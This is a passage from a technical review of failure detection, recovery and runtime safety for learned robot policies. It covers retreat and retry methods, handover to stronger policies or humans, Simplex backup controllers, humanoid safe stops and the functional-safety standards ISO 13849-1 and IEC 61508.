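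The main test used LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tasks with several steps each, and 2,500 attempts per policy with and without Backtrack.

| Policy | Success alone | Success with Backtrack | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

Retreats take time, so the developers doubled the usual time limit for every attempt, with or without Backtrack. Doubling the limit raised success by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points, and the table shows the additional gains from Backtrack. For π0.5, the extra time raised success more than Backtrack did. Its gain from Backtrack fell from 1.6 points to 0.7 on the two of five random seeds that the developers had not used to choose the settings.

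Nearly all of Backtrack's remaining failures came after at least one retreat, so detection was not the main obstacle. Of 30,000 attempts on four sets of tasks, only 29 failed without triggering a retreat. Part of the problem is that the arm returns only approximately to where it was. In a second simulator, retracing the path raised success by 2.8 points, whereas placing the arm instantly in its earlier position raised it by 5.7. A physical robot cannot move instantly, and nobody has yet tested Backtrack on one. On real hardware, a retreating arm could also drag a cable or knock over something it had just put down.

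### When a recovery move lowers the success rate

Let S be the share of attempts that succeed without help and F the share that fail. Suppose that the intervention rescues a fraction c of the failures and spoils a fraction b of the successes. The new success rate is S − bS + cF, so:

change in success rate = cF − bS

The intervention helps only if b/c, the fraction of successes it spoils divided by the fraction of failures it rescues, is less than F/S, the ratio of failures to successes. On LIBERO-Object, an easier set of tasks, π0.5 succeeds 99.2% of the time, or 124 times for every failure. Spoiling 1% of those successes would lower the success rate by 0.99 percentage points, while rescuing every failure would raise it by only 0.8. An intervention that rescues 30% of failures therefore helps only if it spoils fewer than about one success in 400.

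This condition is a rearrangement of the one Vasudev and colleagues derived for software agents. It explains why Backtrack helped policies most on LIBERO-Long, where they fail most often. On the three shorter sets of tasks, the success rate fell slightly with Backtrack in three of the nine combinations of policy and task set.

An interrupted attempt can still succeed, so the fraction b is not the false-alarm rate. With π0-FAST on LIBERO-Long, Backtrack retreated at least once in 33.7% of attempts, while the policy alone fails in 14.7%. So at least 19 in every 100 attempts triggered a retreat they did not need. The success rate still rose by 7.1 points, so the retreats turned at most 7.6 (14.7 − 7.1) in every 100 attempts from successes into failures. At least 60% of the attempts with an unneeded retreat therefore still succeeded.

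Lengthening a retreat can turn a gain in success into a loss. With π0.5 and a threshold of 0.90, a fixed 50-step retreat raised success by 0.8 points, but a retreat of up to 150 steps lowered it by 1.9. The developers suspect that the longer retreats used too much of the time limit, though they did not isolate the cause. An operator who copies a recovery move from one policy to another should therefore measure its effect again.

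### Retrying without repeating the failed actions

One way to keep b at zero is to wait until the attempt has definitely failed, as *FAR* does (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026). The robot then leaves the scene as it is, returns its arm to the starting pose, and changes its policy to make the failed actions less likely before trying again.

The method uses a value network to estimate how close the robot is to succeeding. After a failure, the method compares the estimates before and after each action chunk and treats the 10% of chunks with the worst changes as responsible for the failure. For each of these, the policy proposes 64 alternatives. The method discards those too similar to the failed chunk or too far from it, and keeps the eight that a second network rates highest. It then runs ten short training steps, taking 1.5 to 3 seconds in total, to make the policy more likely to choose these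 alternatives over the failed chunk. During the next attempt, the robot also adds small random movements to explore.

In simulation, with up to five attempts per scene, most of the improvement came from simply trying again:

| Benchmarks | One attempt | Plain retries | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill and RoboSuite | 47.0% | 59.1% | 63.4% |
| RoboMimic | 52.2% | 64.9% | 70.9% |

The hardware test used an xArm robot that closed a drawer, put a lid on a pot and poured tea. Each method had 20 trials per task. FAR could make up to three attempts in each trial, while the base policy had only one. FAR's success rate averaged 11.7 percentage points higher, or about seven more successes in 60 trials, but plain retries might have produced much of that gain. If the proportions were the same as in simulation, avoiding the failed actions would account for about two of the seven extra successes, which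 is too few to show that FAR works better than plain retries on a physical robot.

Hao and colleagues also tried a version that intervened during an attempt whenever the value estimate dropped. In simulation, it succeeded in 56.2% of trials, compared with 68.3% for plain retries and 74.9% for standard FAR. The robot kept returning to earlier positions and stopped making progress, although some of those attempts would have succeeded without intervention. Waiting until the attempt ends avoids this problem but still requires something to recognize the failure, which a person did in the hardware test.

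### How late a repair can still work

Waiting is acceptable if a failed attempt leaves the object within reach and undamaged, but some failures leave almost no time to act. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot arm that carries a box on a flat tray at full speed. Only friction holds the box in place, and once it slides fast enough, even an emergency stop can't save it.

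The researchers found this deadline by replaying each failed run and triggering an emergency stop halfway to the drop. If the box stayed on, they tried a later stop, and if it fell, an earlier one, halving the interval each time until they found the last moment at which stopping worked. They did this in simulation and on the physical arm, where they had to set up the same run again for every replay.

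Their monitor, PREFAIL, tracks the box's motion relative to the tray, and the researchers count an alarm after the deadline as an error. In tests on 254 physical runs, about 94% of its alarms were correct and in time, whereas every version of FAIL-Detect they tried raised an alarm on every run. This scoring rule deserves wider use, because even a monitor that predicts nearly every drop is useless if its alarms come too late.

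PREFAIL's alarms came on average 93% of the way to the deadline, which assumes an immediate emergency stop. Shangguan and colleagues treat later alarms as better because they interrupt less of the work. But if the deadline falls at 0.7 seconds, an alarm at 93% leaves only 0.05 seconds, and any response slower than an emergency stop needs an earlier alarm. In a demonstration, the researchers avoided this problem by slowing the arm gradually as the predicted risk rose. In one run, the arm would have dropped its box at 0.86 seconds, but with the slowdown it finished safely in 1.3 seconds instead of the planned 1.2. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

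A robot with a gripper often has more time. *FastHarness* (2026) describes a robot that dropped a bottle on the way to a bin. A reviewing program checked every action chunk until the robot had picked the bottle up again, about 50 control steps after the recovery began. The robot then completed the task. In another case, the program also confirmed that an earlier part of the job was still intact, so the robot could continue from there. But in a clothes-folding task, 20 reviews triggered no recovery and the task failed.

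The repair also has to match the fault. *ForkCast* (2026) notes that a hidden object may call for a different camera view, while a displaced one may call for a correction to the arm's motion. Its method therefore chooses between carrying on and several prepared repairs at the end of each action chunk. Carrying on should be an option because any repair could spoil an attempt that is going well.

### Handing over to a stronger policy

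If a policy lacks the skill to finish a task, moving the robot's arm back won't help much. Another policy might be able to take over, but running a large model throughout may take too much computation. In *AEGIS*, Chen (2026) tested a compromise in simulation, where the small SmolVLA controlled the robot most of the time and π0.5, about nine times its size, took over when needed.

AEGIS computes a risk score from SmolVLA's internal features. It ignores warnings in the first fifth of the attempt. After that, a score above the threshold hands control to π0.5 at the end of the current action chunk. π0.5 keeps control for at least three chunks, and control returns to SmolVLA only after the score has stayed below a second, lower threshold. Without that gap between the thresholds, a borderline score could switch control back and forth.

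Chen ran 700 attempts with each method from matching starting conditions. SmolVLA alone succeeded in 54. AEGIS rescued 65 of the 646 failures and spoiled 10 of the 54 successes, so c is 10.1% and b is 18.5%:

0.101 × 0.923 − 0.185 × 0.077 = 0.079

The success rate rose from 7.7% to 15.6%. Handing over control for a similar share of the time without the score rescued only 30 or 33 failures, depending on how Chen chose the moments. Using the score therefore helped choose when to hand over, which an AUROC alone could not have shown.

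Even so, the same c and b would help only a policy that fails more than 65% of the time. Because so few attempts succeeded without help, this break-even failure rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 76%. That whole range is far above the failure rate an operator would accept in a working robot.

The baseline is also odd. In the Backtrack tests, SmolVLA succeeded in 85% of attempts on the same set of tasks and π0.5 in 98%, but in Chen's main run π0.5 succeeded in only 36% when it had control throughout. Different time limits or model versions may explain some of the gap, but results from a backup that fails most of the time are weak evidence about handovers to a competent one. With SmolVLA at 85%, AEGIS's measured c and b would lower the success rate by 14 percentage points, although a better backup would presumably spoil fewer attempts.

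A rollback method in the same test rescued 15.5% of failures, more than AEGIS did. Chen describes the method in some places as rerunning the weak policy and in another as running a strong one. If it reran the weak policy, then rolling back and retrying rescued more failures than switching to a stronger policy.

*Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) has π0.5 call another model, Astra, for help. The system scores π0.5 every five actions and hands control to Astra when four of the last five scores exceed a threshold, or immediately if one score exceeds a higher threshold. The four-of-five rule filters out brief spikes but delays the handover by at least 15 actions after the first high score. After the handover, the system deletes π0.5's queued actions, and Astra either corrects the gripper's position or gives control back. π0.5 must make a new plan before it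 resumes, because its old plan did not account for any movement of the arm by Astra.

### Calling a person

People can help a robot in two ways, according to the survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). They can watch and correct it, sometimes just by speaking, or the robot can ask for help when it detects a problem. Watching requires constant attention. A person who waits for the robot to ask can do other work, but arrives without knowing what has happened.

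Astra's inputs are a good starting point for what to tell whoever takes over: images from the external and wrist cameras, the instruction, the robot's state, the actions the policy was about to take, and the history of the attempt. A person also needs to know why the alarm went off, what the grippers are holding and how long the robot can safely wait. For the packing robot, a useful message might be "left hand full, right hand has missed three times, box leaves in 20 seconds", whereas a flashing light wouldn't tell the person what to do.

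People's response times vary widely. On Telrandhe and Sharma's cube-moving arm, a reset took 8.8 seconds with the person close by. Experiments on automated driving suggest how long people might take if they were doing something else first. In a driving simulator, Eriksson and Stanton found in 2017 that drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. Supervising a robot is a different task, and someone responsible for many robots may take longer.

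No one could respond within the 0.05 seconds of the tray example, so the robot must be able to reach a safe state by itself and wait there. A slow response then reduces output instead of causing damage. A robot halfway through pouring tea cannot safely freeze, so it has to set the pot upright before it calls for help.

### False alarms and attention

A person who receives many false alarms may stop answering. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested this in 1995 with students who worked on a computer task while alarms went off. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine. About nine in ten students answered roughly that share of the alarms, so they ignored many real ones.

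The effect on a robot monitor could be severe. In the RESCUE simulations, 66% of the alarms from the counter of steps since progress were genuine. If the policy failed in only 1% of attempts, and the counter's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only 11% of its alarms would be genuine. The counter detects 88% of failures, but an operator who answered a random 11% of its alarms would deal with only about 10% of failures.

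This calculation is probably too pessimistic for an operator who can check a camera image and reject a false alarm in a few seconds rather than ignore it. But it shows that false alarms can be harmful even when each one takes little robot time.

### How many robots one person can look after

If 20 robots each have an MTBI of 30 minutes and each call takes two minutes, the robots together make 40 calls an hour. That is 80 minutes of work per hour, which is more than one person can do.

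In practice, a queue forms, and a robot in the queue makes no further calls. If calls arrive independently and both the running times and the lengths of calls vary randomly (with exponential distributions), the standard queueing model gives these averages:

| Robots | People | Each person busy | Robot stopped per call | Robots running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 95% | 11.9 min | 72% |
| 10 | 1 | 59% | 3.9 min | 88% |
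| 20 | 2 | 61% | 2.8 min | 91% |

With one person for all 20 robots, a two-minute problem stops a robot for almost 12 minutes. Hiring a second person cuts this to about three minutes. Sharing all 20 robots also works better than taking ten each, because neither person sits idle while the other has a queue.

An MTBI of 30 minutes is also optimistic. The robot needed 26 interventions in the hour-long test of Habilis-β. At two minutes each, those would take 52 minutes of a person's time for one robot. Fewer false alarms would also help. If a third of the 80 minutes went on false alarms, eliminating them would leave 53 minutes, which one person could just about manage, though with long queues.

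The table also assumes that robots fail independently, which a fleet running the same policy often won't. The afternoon sun may reach every conveyor at once, a supplier may change its packaging, or an update may introduce the same fault into every robot. Suppose that ten of the 20 robots call within the same minute. One person needs 20 minutes to clear the queue, so the last robot waits 18 minutes for help. If calls were independent and averaged 40 an hour, ten would arrive in the same minute about once in 700 years of continuous running, but a shared cause such as glare could produce that many on any sunny afternoon. A power outage caused a similar surge of calls from Waymo's driverless taxis.

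Calls for help can cluster, so an operator can't work out staffing from the average number of calls alone. The logs should record the time and apparent cause of every call to show how often this happens. Grouping simultaneous alarms by cause would also help, because one person can fix a shared cause, for example by closing a blind or withdrawing a faulty update, much faster than they can rescue ten robots. Until help arrives, every robot in the queue has to be able to wait safely.

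## Backup controllers that enforce physical safety limits

A robot waiting for a technician needs a safe state to wait in and a reliable way to reach it. The learned failure detectors described earlier can't provide this because they miss some failures. To prevent physical harm, engineers use a safeguard that only checks whether a simpler controller, whose behavior they can prove, could still keep the robot within its limits. The safeguard doesn't need to predict whether the policy will fail.

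### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), engineers first used it to try out complicated new controllers on safety-critical machines. The general approach is called runtime assurance.

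Simplex has three parts. A high-performance controller, here the learned policy, does the work but comes with no proof of safety. A backup controller may be slower or clumsier, but it is simple enough to analyse mathematically. A decision module chooses which of the two drives the motors, repeating these steps many times a second:

1. It reads the robot's state, such as its position, heading and speed.
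2. It takes the action that the learned policy proposes and predicts the state that would follow.
3. If the backup could still keep the robot safe from that predicted state, the module passes the action to the motors.
4. If not, it discards the action and hands control to the backup.

The handover in step 4 works because the robot's current state passed the same test one cycle earlier. If the robot starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, and the predictions are correct, it will always be in such a state. This holds for any policy, even one that outputs random numbers.

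The region of attraction contains every state from which the backup will eventually bring the robot back to where it should be, such as the middle of its path. But a robot can hit something on the way back, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*. The decision module therefore tests whether the robot's state is in a smaller set, the recoverable set, which contains only the states from which the robot also stays within its limits as it returns.

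The backup must also keep working when the policy's software fails. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network under Linux and keep the sensors, motors, backup and decision module in an isolated partition of the same chip. If the network crashes or delivers an action too late, the backup takes over.

### Working out the switching margin

Suppose a mobile robot drives straight towards a wall and its backup controller only brakes. At speed v and deceleration a, the robot needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If the state is known exactly and the brakes act at once, the recoverable set contains every state in which the wall is at least that far away.

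In practice, the robot travels some distance before the brakes take effect. The sensor reading is already slightly old, the module decides only at fixed intervals, and the brakes need time to respond. If these delays add up to τ, the module must switch while the distance to the wall is still at least:

margin = v × τ + v² / (2a)

For example, a robot might move at 1 m/s and be able to decelerate at 5 m/s². If the sensor reading is 0.08 s old, the module decides every 0.05 s and the brakes take 0.07 s to respond, the total delay is 0.2 s. The robot covers 0.2 m before it starts braking and 0.1 m while braking, so it needs a margin of 0.3 m. The table shows how the margin changes if one condition changes.

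| Condition | Margin |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.30 m |
| The policy may accelerate at 2 m/s² during the delay | 0.44 m |
| The floor is wet and deceleration is only 2.5 m/s² | 0.40 m |
| The module checks once per 0.5 s of actions instead of every 0.05 s | 0.75 m |
| The robot moves at 2 m/s | 0.80 m |

The fourth row matters for a policy that outputs action chunks. If the module approves a whole chunk at once, the robot may be half a second into it before the next check. The module should therefore check every action as the robot executes it.

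People need a larger margin than walls because they move. ISO 13855, the standard for placing protective sensors, assumes a person walks at 1.6 m/s. The robot in the example takes 0.4 s to stop, including the delay, and a person walking towards it covers 0.64 m in that time. The robot therefore has to react when the person is 0.94 m away.

### Safety filters

The Simplex architecture either accepts the policy's action or replaces it. A safety filter changes the action as little as needed to keep the robot in the safe set, usually by solving a small optimization problem in every control cycle.

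For example, a filter might limit the robot's speed towards a wall to 2d metres per second, where d is the distance to the wall in metres. At 0.3 m, the limit is 0.6 m/s. If the policy outputs 1 m/s towards the wall and 0.5 m/s along it, the filter reduces only the first, to 0.6 m/s. The robot can keep working beside the wall, whereas a Simplex backup that only brakes would have stopped it. Engineers call a function like d, which measures how much room is left, a control barrier function.

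Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, developed a related rule for robots that are still learning. The policy can do anything inside the safe set, and the safeguard overrides it only at the edge. To find the set, they assumed that disturbances such as gusts of wind always push in the worst possible direction. They tested the rule on a small quadrotor, which learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground without crashing.

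Both designs depend on a model of how the robot moves. If an engineer assumes a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² for a robot that can manage 5, the safeguard will interrupt the robot where it could have worked safely. If the engineer assumes 5 and the robot manages only 2.5, the robot will reach the wall at 0.7 m/s.

Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the second kind of error by turning on a fan that the quadrotor had never encountered. With the safety rule alone, the quadrotor could hit the ground, so they had it compare its predicted and actual motion and retreat when the two no longer matched. This reduces the danger from a bad model, but the robot has to detect the mismatch before it crashes.

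Rapid switching is another problem. If the policy keeps driving the robot at the wall and the backup keeps pulling it away, control may alternate between them, which can make the robot unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. Filters have a similar problem at the edge of the safe set, where small fluctuations turn the constraint on and off. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that the resulting jerky commands wear out the motors.

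A filter can also fail to find a safe action in time, or at all. For example, if two people approach a robot from opposite sides, moving away from one brings it closer to the other. A Simplex backup avoids this problem because engineers work out beforehand which situations it can handle.

Averaging the policy's command with the backup's is hard to prove safe, because two safe commands can average to an unsafe one. If the policy steers left around a post and the backup steers right, the average steers the robot into the post.

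### A learned controller on a delivery robot

In a 2026 study, Jäger and colleagues tested Simplex on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path, as it would on a pavement. The backup was a path-following rule that steers towards a point further along the path. They used two versions, a slower one with a larger recoverable set and a faster one with a smaller set. Computing the recoverable set for one version took about 100 minutes on a laptop. The decision module on the robot then only had to look up whether a state was in the set. This took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, out of a 50-millisecond control cycle.

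The first tests were simulations that used the same equations as the proof. The path-following rule also replaced the learned policy, with an injected fault that reversed its steering. Predicting one cycle ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 m in all 4,000 runs. The physical robot behaved very differently. The table totals its results on circular tracks of three curvatures, with each version of the backup alone and with both together.

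| Prediction | Times the backup took over | Times the robot crossed the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (1 cycle) | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s (5 cycles) | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s (10 cycles) | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s (15 cycles) | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The proof was mathematically correct, but its equations left out wheel slip, motor delay and limits on acceleration. The researchers compensated by predicting further ahead until the robot stayed within its limit. This repair is sensible, but it means the evidence for the working system comes from tests, not from the proof. There were no violations in 70 takeovers, but the true violation rate could still be as high as about 4%.

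Using two versions of the backup brought little benefit. In simulation, the robot strayed an average of 0.44 m from the path before the backup took over, compared with 0.41 m or 0.39 m with a single version. On the physical robot, all three violations at 0.5 s occurred with both versions, when the module switched directly to the faster one. A backup should be simple, and this one had become complicated enough to cause failures.

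Finally, the team trained a neural network to imitate recordings of a person steering the robot, then let it drive a city route. They set the prediction to 0.6 s. In three runs, the robot strayed at most 0.37, 0.39 and 0.41 m from its path. The backup took over three times, for about a second or less each time, not counting brief activations at the start and end of the route. Since the robot never came near the limit, these runs mainly show that the backup rarely interrupts a competent policy. The fault tests provide the evidence that it can restrain a bad one.

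### Letting the safety layer use learned perception

A backup that can't distinguish harmless objects from dangerous ones will stop for both. Perception Simplex, a design for self-driving cars that pairs a learned driving system with a simple obstacle detector, had this weakness. The detector uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and engineers can prove that it will find any object above a certain height at a given distance. If the learned system misses such an object, the car brakes. But the detector doesn't take lanes into account, so the car may also stop for something parked safely in the next lane.

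*Synergistic Simplex*, by Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), adds two-way communication between the safety layer and the learned system. When the safety layer finds an obstacle that the learned system has missed, it sends the location to the learned planner, which can propose a new route. The car follows this route only if it passes the safety check, and otherwise brakes. The safety layer may also use a learned output, such as the position of the lane markings, to adjust how strongly the car reacts. For an object in the next lane, the car releases the accelerator instead of braking.

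The safety layer may use only outputs that are independent of the function it protects. If it protects obstacle detection, for example, it may use lane detection output as long as neither function depends on the other. It may not use output from an early processing step that prepares images for the obstacle detector, because one fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the safety layer.

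Bansal and colleagues tested the design in simulation by making the learned system miss a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each setup:

| System | Obstacle in own lane | Obstacle near own lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | collided in every run | finished 100% of runs |
| Perception Simplex | stopped in every run | finished 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex (lane information only) | stopped in every run | finished 70% |

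In a separate simulator, the researchers tested sending obstacle locations to the planner. The car finished 29 of the 39 runs that had an obstacle in its lane, because it often changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop. The researchers have not yet tested both directions in one system.

Their proof assumes that obstacles don't move, sensors work and lane detection is correct. If the learned system misses an obstacle and misplaces the lane, a car using Synergistic Simplex may only slow down for an object directly ahead, whereas Perception Simplex would brake. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but under their formula it can be large. Suppose that a lane error alone causes an accident 20% of the time, an unhandled missed obstacle does so 90% of the time, and a lane error makes the safety layer respond wrongly 90% of the time. When both errors occur, the chance of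 an accident is 20% with Perception Simplex, 85% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% with no safety layer.

How often both errors occur together is therefore crucial. In this test, a single neural network produced both outputs from the same sensor data, so heavy rain or glare could well affect both. The lane information would be a safer input if it came from a separate system, such as a stored map.

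### When to return control to the policy

If the backup returned control as soon as the robot was back in the recoverable set, control could switch back and forth rapidly. To limit this, the 2025 design by Jäger and colleagues keeps the backup in control for a minimum time, called the dwell time. AEGIS instead leaves a gap between the thresholds for taking and returning control. In the wall example, the backup might take over at 0.3 m and return control at 0.5 m. The 2026 version for the delivery robot similarly returns control only when the robot is inside a small region around its path.

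The backup must restore the safety margin before it returns control to the policy. If the robot was approaching a wall, a backup that only brakes will leave it too close to hand back control. The backup must be able to reverse, or the safety module must let the policy make moves that lead away from the wall. If the backup has to take over again within seconds of returning control, the policy is probably repeating its mistake, and the robot should call for a person.

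After a stop to protect a person, the robot shouldn't restart by itself. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot cell in which the stop stays in force until an operator has cleared the area and confirmed this on a control panel. A robot in a safe state may still be unable to finish its task. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats reaching a safe state, restoring the conditions for the task and resuming the task as separate steps. If the packing robot stops for a hand in the bin, it may need to check whether its box has already left.

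### Robots that cannot simply stop

For most factory machines, the safe state is to have no power. The standard IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Emergency stops must generally be category 0 or 1, but the standard allows an exception where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard. Many mobile robots and some arms need this exception or a special design.

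| Robot | Danger from a plain stop | A better exit state |
|---|---|---|
| Arm holding a load | The arm sags or the gripper opens | Brakes lock the joints, and a spring keeps the gripper closed |
| Two-legged robot | It falls over | Balanced standing, then sitting or kneeling |
| Road vehicle | It blocks traffic | Parked at the roadside |
| Drone | It drops from the sky | Landed at a clear site |

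Vehicle engineers call such an exit state a minimum risk condition. The robot must be able to reach it from wherever it is when trouble starts, using whatever sensors, motors and battery charge remain. A car whose cameras have failed may be unable to pull over safely, so it needs a second, simpler exit state, such as slowing to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights on.

Two-legged robots are the hardest to stop safely because standing still requires constant control. Ding and colleagues built a work cell for a Unitree G1 humanoid with a light curtain, an emergency stop button and a certified safety controller. Each of these can trigger a stop, but the robot's own balancing policy has to execute it, and nobody knows how often that policy fails. A robot with one foot in the air has to finish its step before it can stop, and braking too sharply can tip it over.

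The researchers cut the robot's communication link in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. The team has not yet reported how reliably the robot stops when someone walks in.

The slow reaction also means the robot needs a lot of clear space around it. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds, in which a walking person covers 1.76 m, more than the 1.5 m width of the cell. This includes 39 milliseconds for the wireless link. If the link fails, the robot may wait up to 192 milliseconds before it starts to stop, which raises the total to about 1.27 seconds and the distance to 2.0 m.

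A humanoid's decision module therefore needs to know whether the robot could still stop upright. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict this. They recorded a G1 taking objects from a conveyor cart and carrying them away, then simulated what would have happened if the robot had stopped at various moments. Most of the failed stops were collisions, not falls. The backup raised the robot's arms into a standard pose without regard to its surroundings, so the arms could hit the equipment if the robot was stopped while picking up or putting down an object. A different pose would probably avoid many of these collisions.

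On five new recordings from the physical robot, the network correctly classified 94.1% of the states in which stopping was unsafe and 70.0% of those in which it was safe. The labels apparently came from simulated stops, so these figures measure agreement with the simulator more than success on the real floor. In simulation, higher floor friction reduced the share of unsafe states classified correctly from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot tripped over its own feet when it stopped. A learned predictor like this also weakens the main advantage of Simplex, a decision module simple enough to verify.

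If the robot can no longer stop upright, a controlled fall may be the best remaining option. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) presents Safe-Stop, a method that chooses between the two. In simulation, its stopping policy succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states, and 99.78% of the states that Safe-Stop classified as stoppable were stoppable. It wrongly classified 3.89% of the unstoppable states as stoppable, and in those cases the robot would try to stay upright and fall anyway.

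Neura Robotics takes a similar approach with its 176-pound (80 kg) humanoid, 4NE1. Its founder, David Reger, said in a Mint article that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to regain its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself instead of toppling sideways. This should make the fall less dangerous to people nearby, but not to someone kneeling at the robot's feet. The article includes no test results. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robot's arms on a wheeled base that also holds the heavy battery. On flat factory floors, wheels seem the better choice until someone can show how often a balancing robot fails to stop.

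### What the guarantee assumes and what it leaves out

A proof that a backup controller keeps the robot within its limits applies only if the robot starts in the recoverable set and its state estimate is accurate to within a stated error. The robot's motion must also match the model, the decision module must run on time, and the brakes or balancing controller must work. The surroundings must stay within assumed bounds too. For example, a margin calculated for people walking may be too small if someone runs at the robot.

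Engineers can add known errors to the margin. If the robot's position may be off by 5 cm, the 0.3 m margin becomes 0.35 m. But no margin helps if the sensors miss an object. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, warn that perception errors carry over into any explicit description of the scene that a safety rule uses. For example, a rule to stay half a metre away from people can fail if the robot doesn't detect someone or misjudges where they are.

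Even with perfect sensors, some hazards are hard to express as limits on distance, speed or force. A robot can hand someone a knife blade-first, put a cup of hot tea within a toddler's reach or mix two cleaning products that produce poisonous gas, while moving slowly and touching nobody. An engineer could write a rule against each of these, but would have to anticipate it, and the robot would need a learned model to recognize the toddler or read the label. That model could trigger a stop in many cases, but it could not provide the guarantee that makes a simple backup worth having.

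For these hazards, restricting the robot's job may be more effective than monitoring the robot. A kitchen robot that has no access to knives or cleaning products needs no rule about handling them. Distance and speed limits can then address the remaining collision risk.

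## How much risk reduction a monitor may be credited with

Engineers credit a monitor when they rely on it in the calculation that shows a robot is safe enough to use. If they assume that the monitor stops 99 of every 100 dangerous movements, they have credited it with reducing the risk from those movements by a factor of 100. If it stops only 90, the risk is ten times higher than they calculated. Engineers don't need to credit task monitors, because nobody's safety depends on them.

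### From a hazard to a required level

The engineer starts with a hazard analysis, a list of the ways the robot could hurt someone. On the packing line, the arm could crush a hand in a supply bin, or an object could fall on someone's foot. Under ISO 13849-1, the main standard for the safety-related controls of machines, the engineer then judges how serious each injury would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. A crushed hand may never heal and workers reach into the bins often, but they can sometimes pull back in time. The required performance level is therefore d, the second highest of five levels that run from a to e. If nobody could pull back in time, the required level would be e.

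The level applies to a whole safety function, such as "stop the arm when a hand enters the bin". This function includes the sensor, the computer that interprets its signal and the contactor (a heavy switch) that cuts the power. Even a perfect monitor can't protect anyone if the contactor is jammed.

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take each part in turn and write down how it could fail, what would happen and what would reveal the failure. For a camera-based safety monitor, part of the analysis might look like this:

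| Part | Failure | Effect | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | The image freezes | The bin appears empty | A check that the image keeps changing |
| Computer | The result comes late | The arm stops too late | A watchdog timer |
| Neural network | It takes a gloved hand for stock | The arm doesn't stop | Nothing inside the monitor |
| Contactor | Its contacts weld together | The arm keeps its power | A feedback contact |
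| Recovery move | The arm backs into someone | The safeguard causes the injury | A separate person detector |

The neural network is the hardest part to analyse. A contactor can fail in only a few ways, all known to engineers, but the network could miss a hand under countless combinations of glove, lighting and angle. Listing all of these as one failure, "misses a hand", gives no estimate of how likely any of them is.

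### Failure rates and integrity levels

Probability of failure on demand (PFD) suits a safeguard that rarely has to act. A relay that should cut the power may fail silently months before anyone needs it. If such unnoticed dangerous failures occur at a rate λ per hour, and a technician tests the relay every T hours, a failed relay stays in service for half the test interval on average. The chance of finding it broken at a random moment is therefore:

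PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

Automatic self-tests reduce λ, the rate of dangerous failures that go unnoticed. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that these tests detect, weighted by how often each failure occurs. Suppose a relay has two dangerous failures per million hours, and self-tests detect 90% of them and stop the robot. That leaves 0.2 unnoticed dangerous failures per million hours. With one manual test a year (every 8,760 hours), the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.0000002 × 8,760 / 2, or about 1 in 1,100.

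On a packing line, people may reach into the bins every few minutes, so someone will reach in almost immediately after a relay fails silently. The accident rate then roughly equals the rate at which the relay fails unnoticed, and reaching in more often barely changes it. Engineers therefore rate frequently used safeguards by their average number of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into safety integrity levels (SILs). The table shows how these levels correspond to the performance levels in ISO 13849-1. The last column applies to safeguards that have to act no more than once a year.

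| Performance level | SIL | Average time between dangerous failures | PFD for the same SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | none |
| b | 1 | 100,000 to 333,000 hours | 1% to 10% |
| c | 1 | 333,000 to 1 million hours | 1% to 10% |
| d | 2 | 1 to 10 million hours | 0.1% to 1% |
| e | 3 | 10 to 100 million hours | 0.01% to 0.1% |

IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, which machine builders do not use. A low failure rate alone is not enough to meet a level. Robot makers usually build level d functions with two channels so that no single fault disables them. Both standards also have rules for developing the software.

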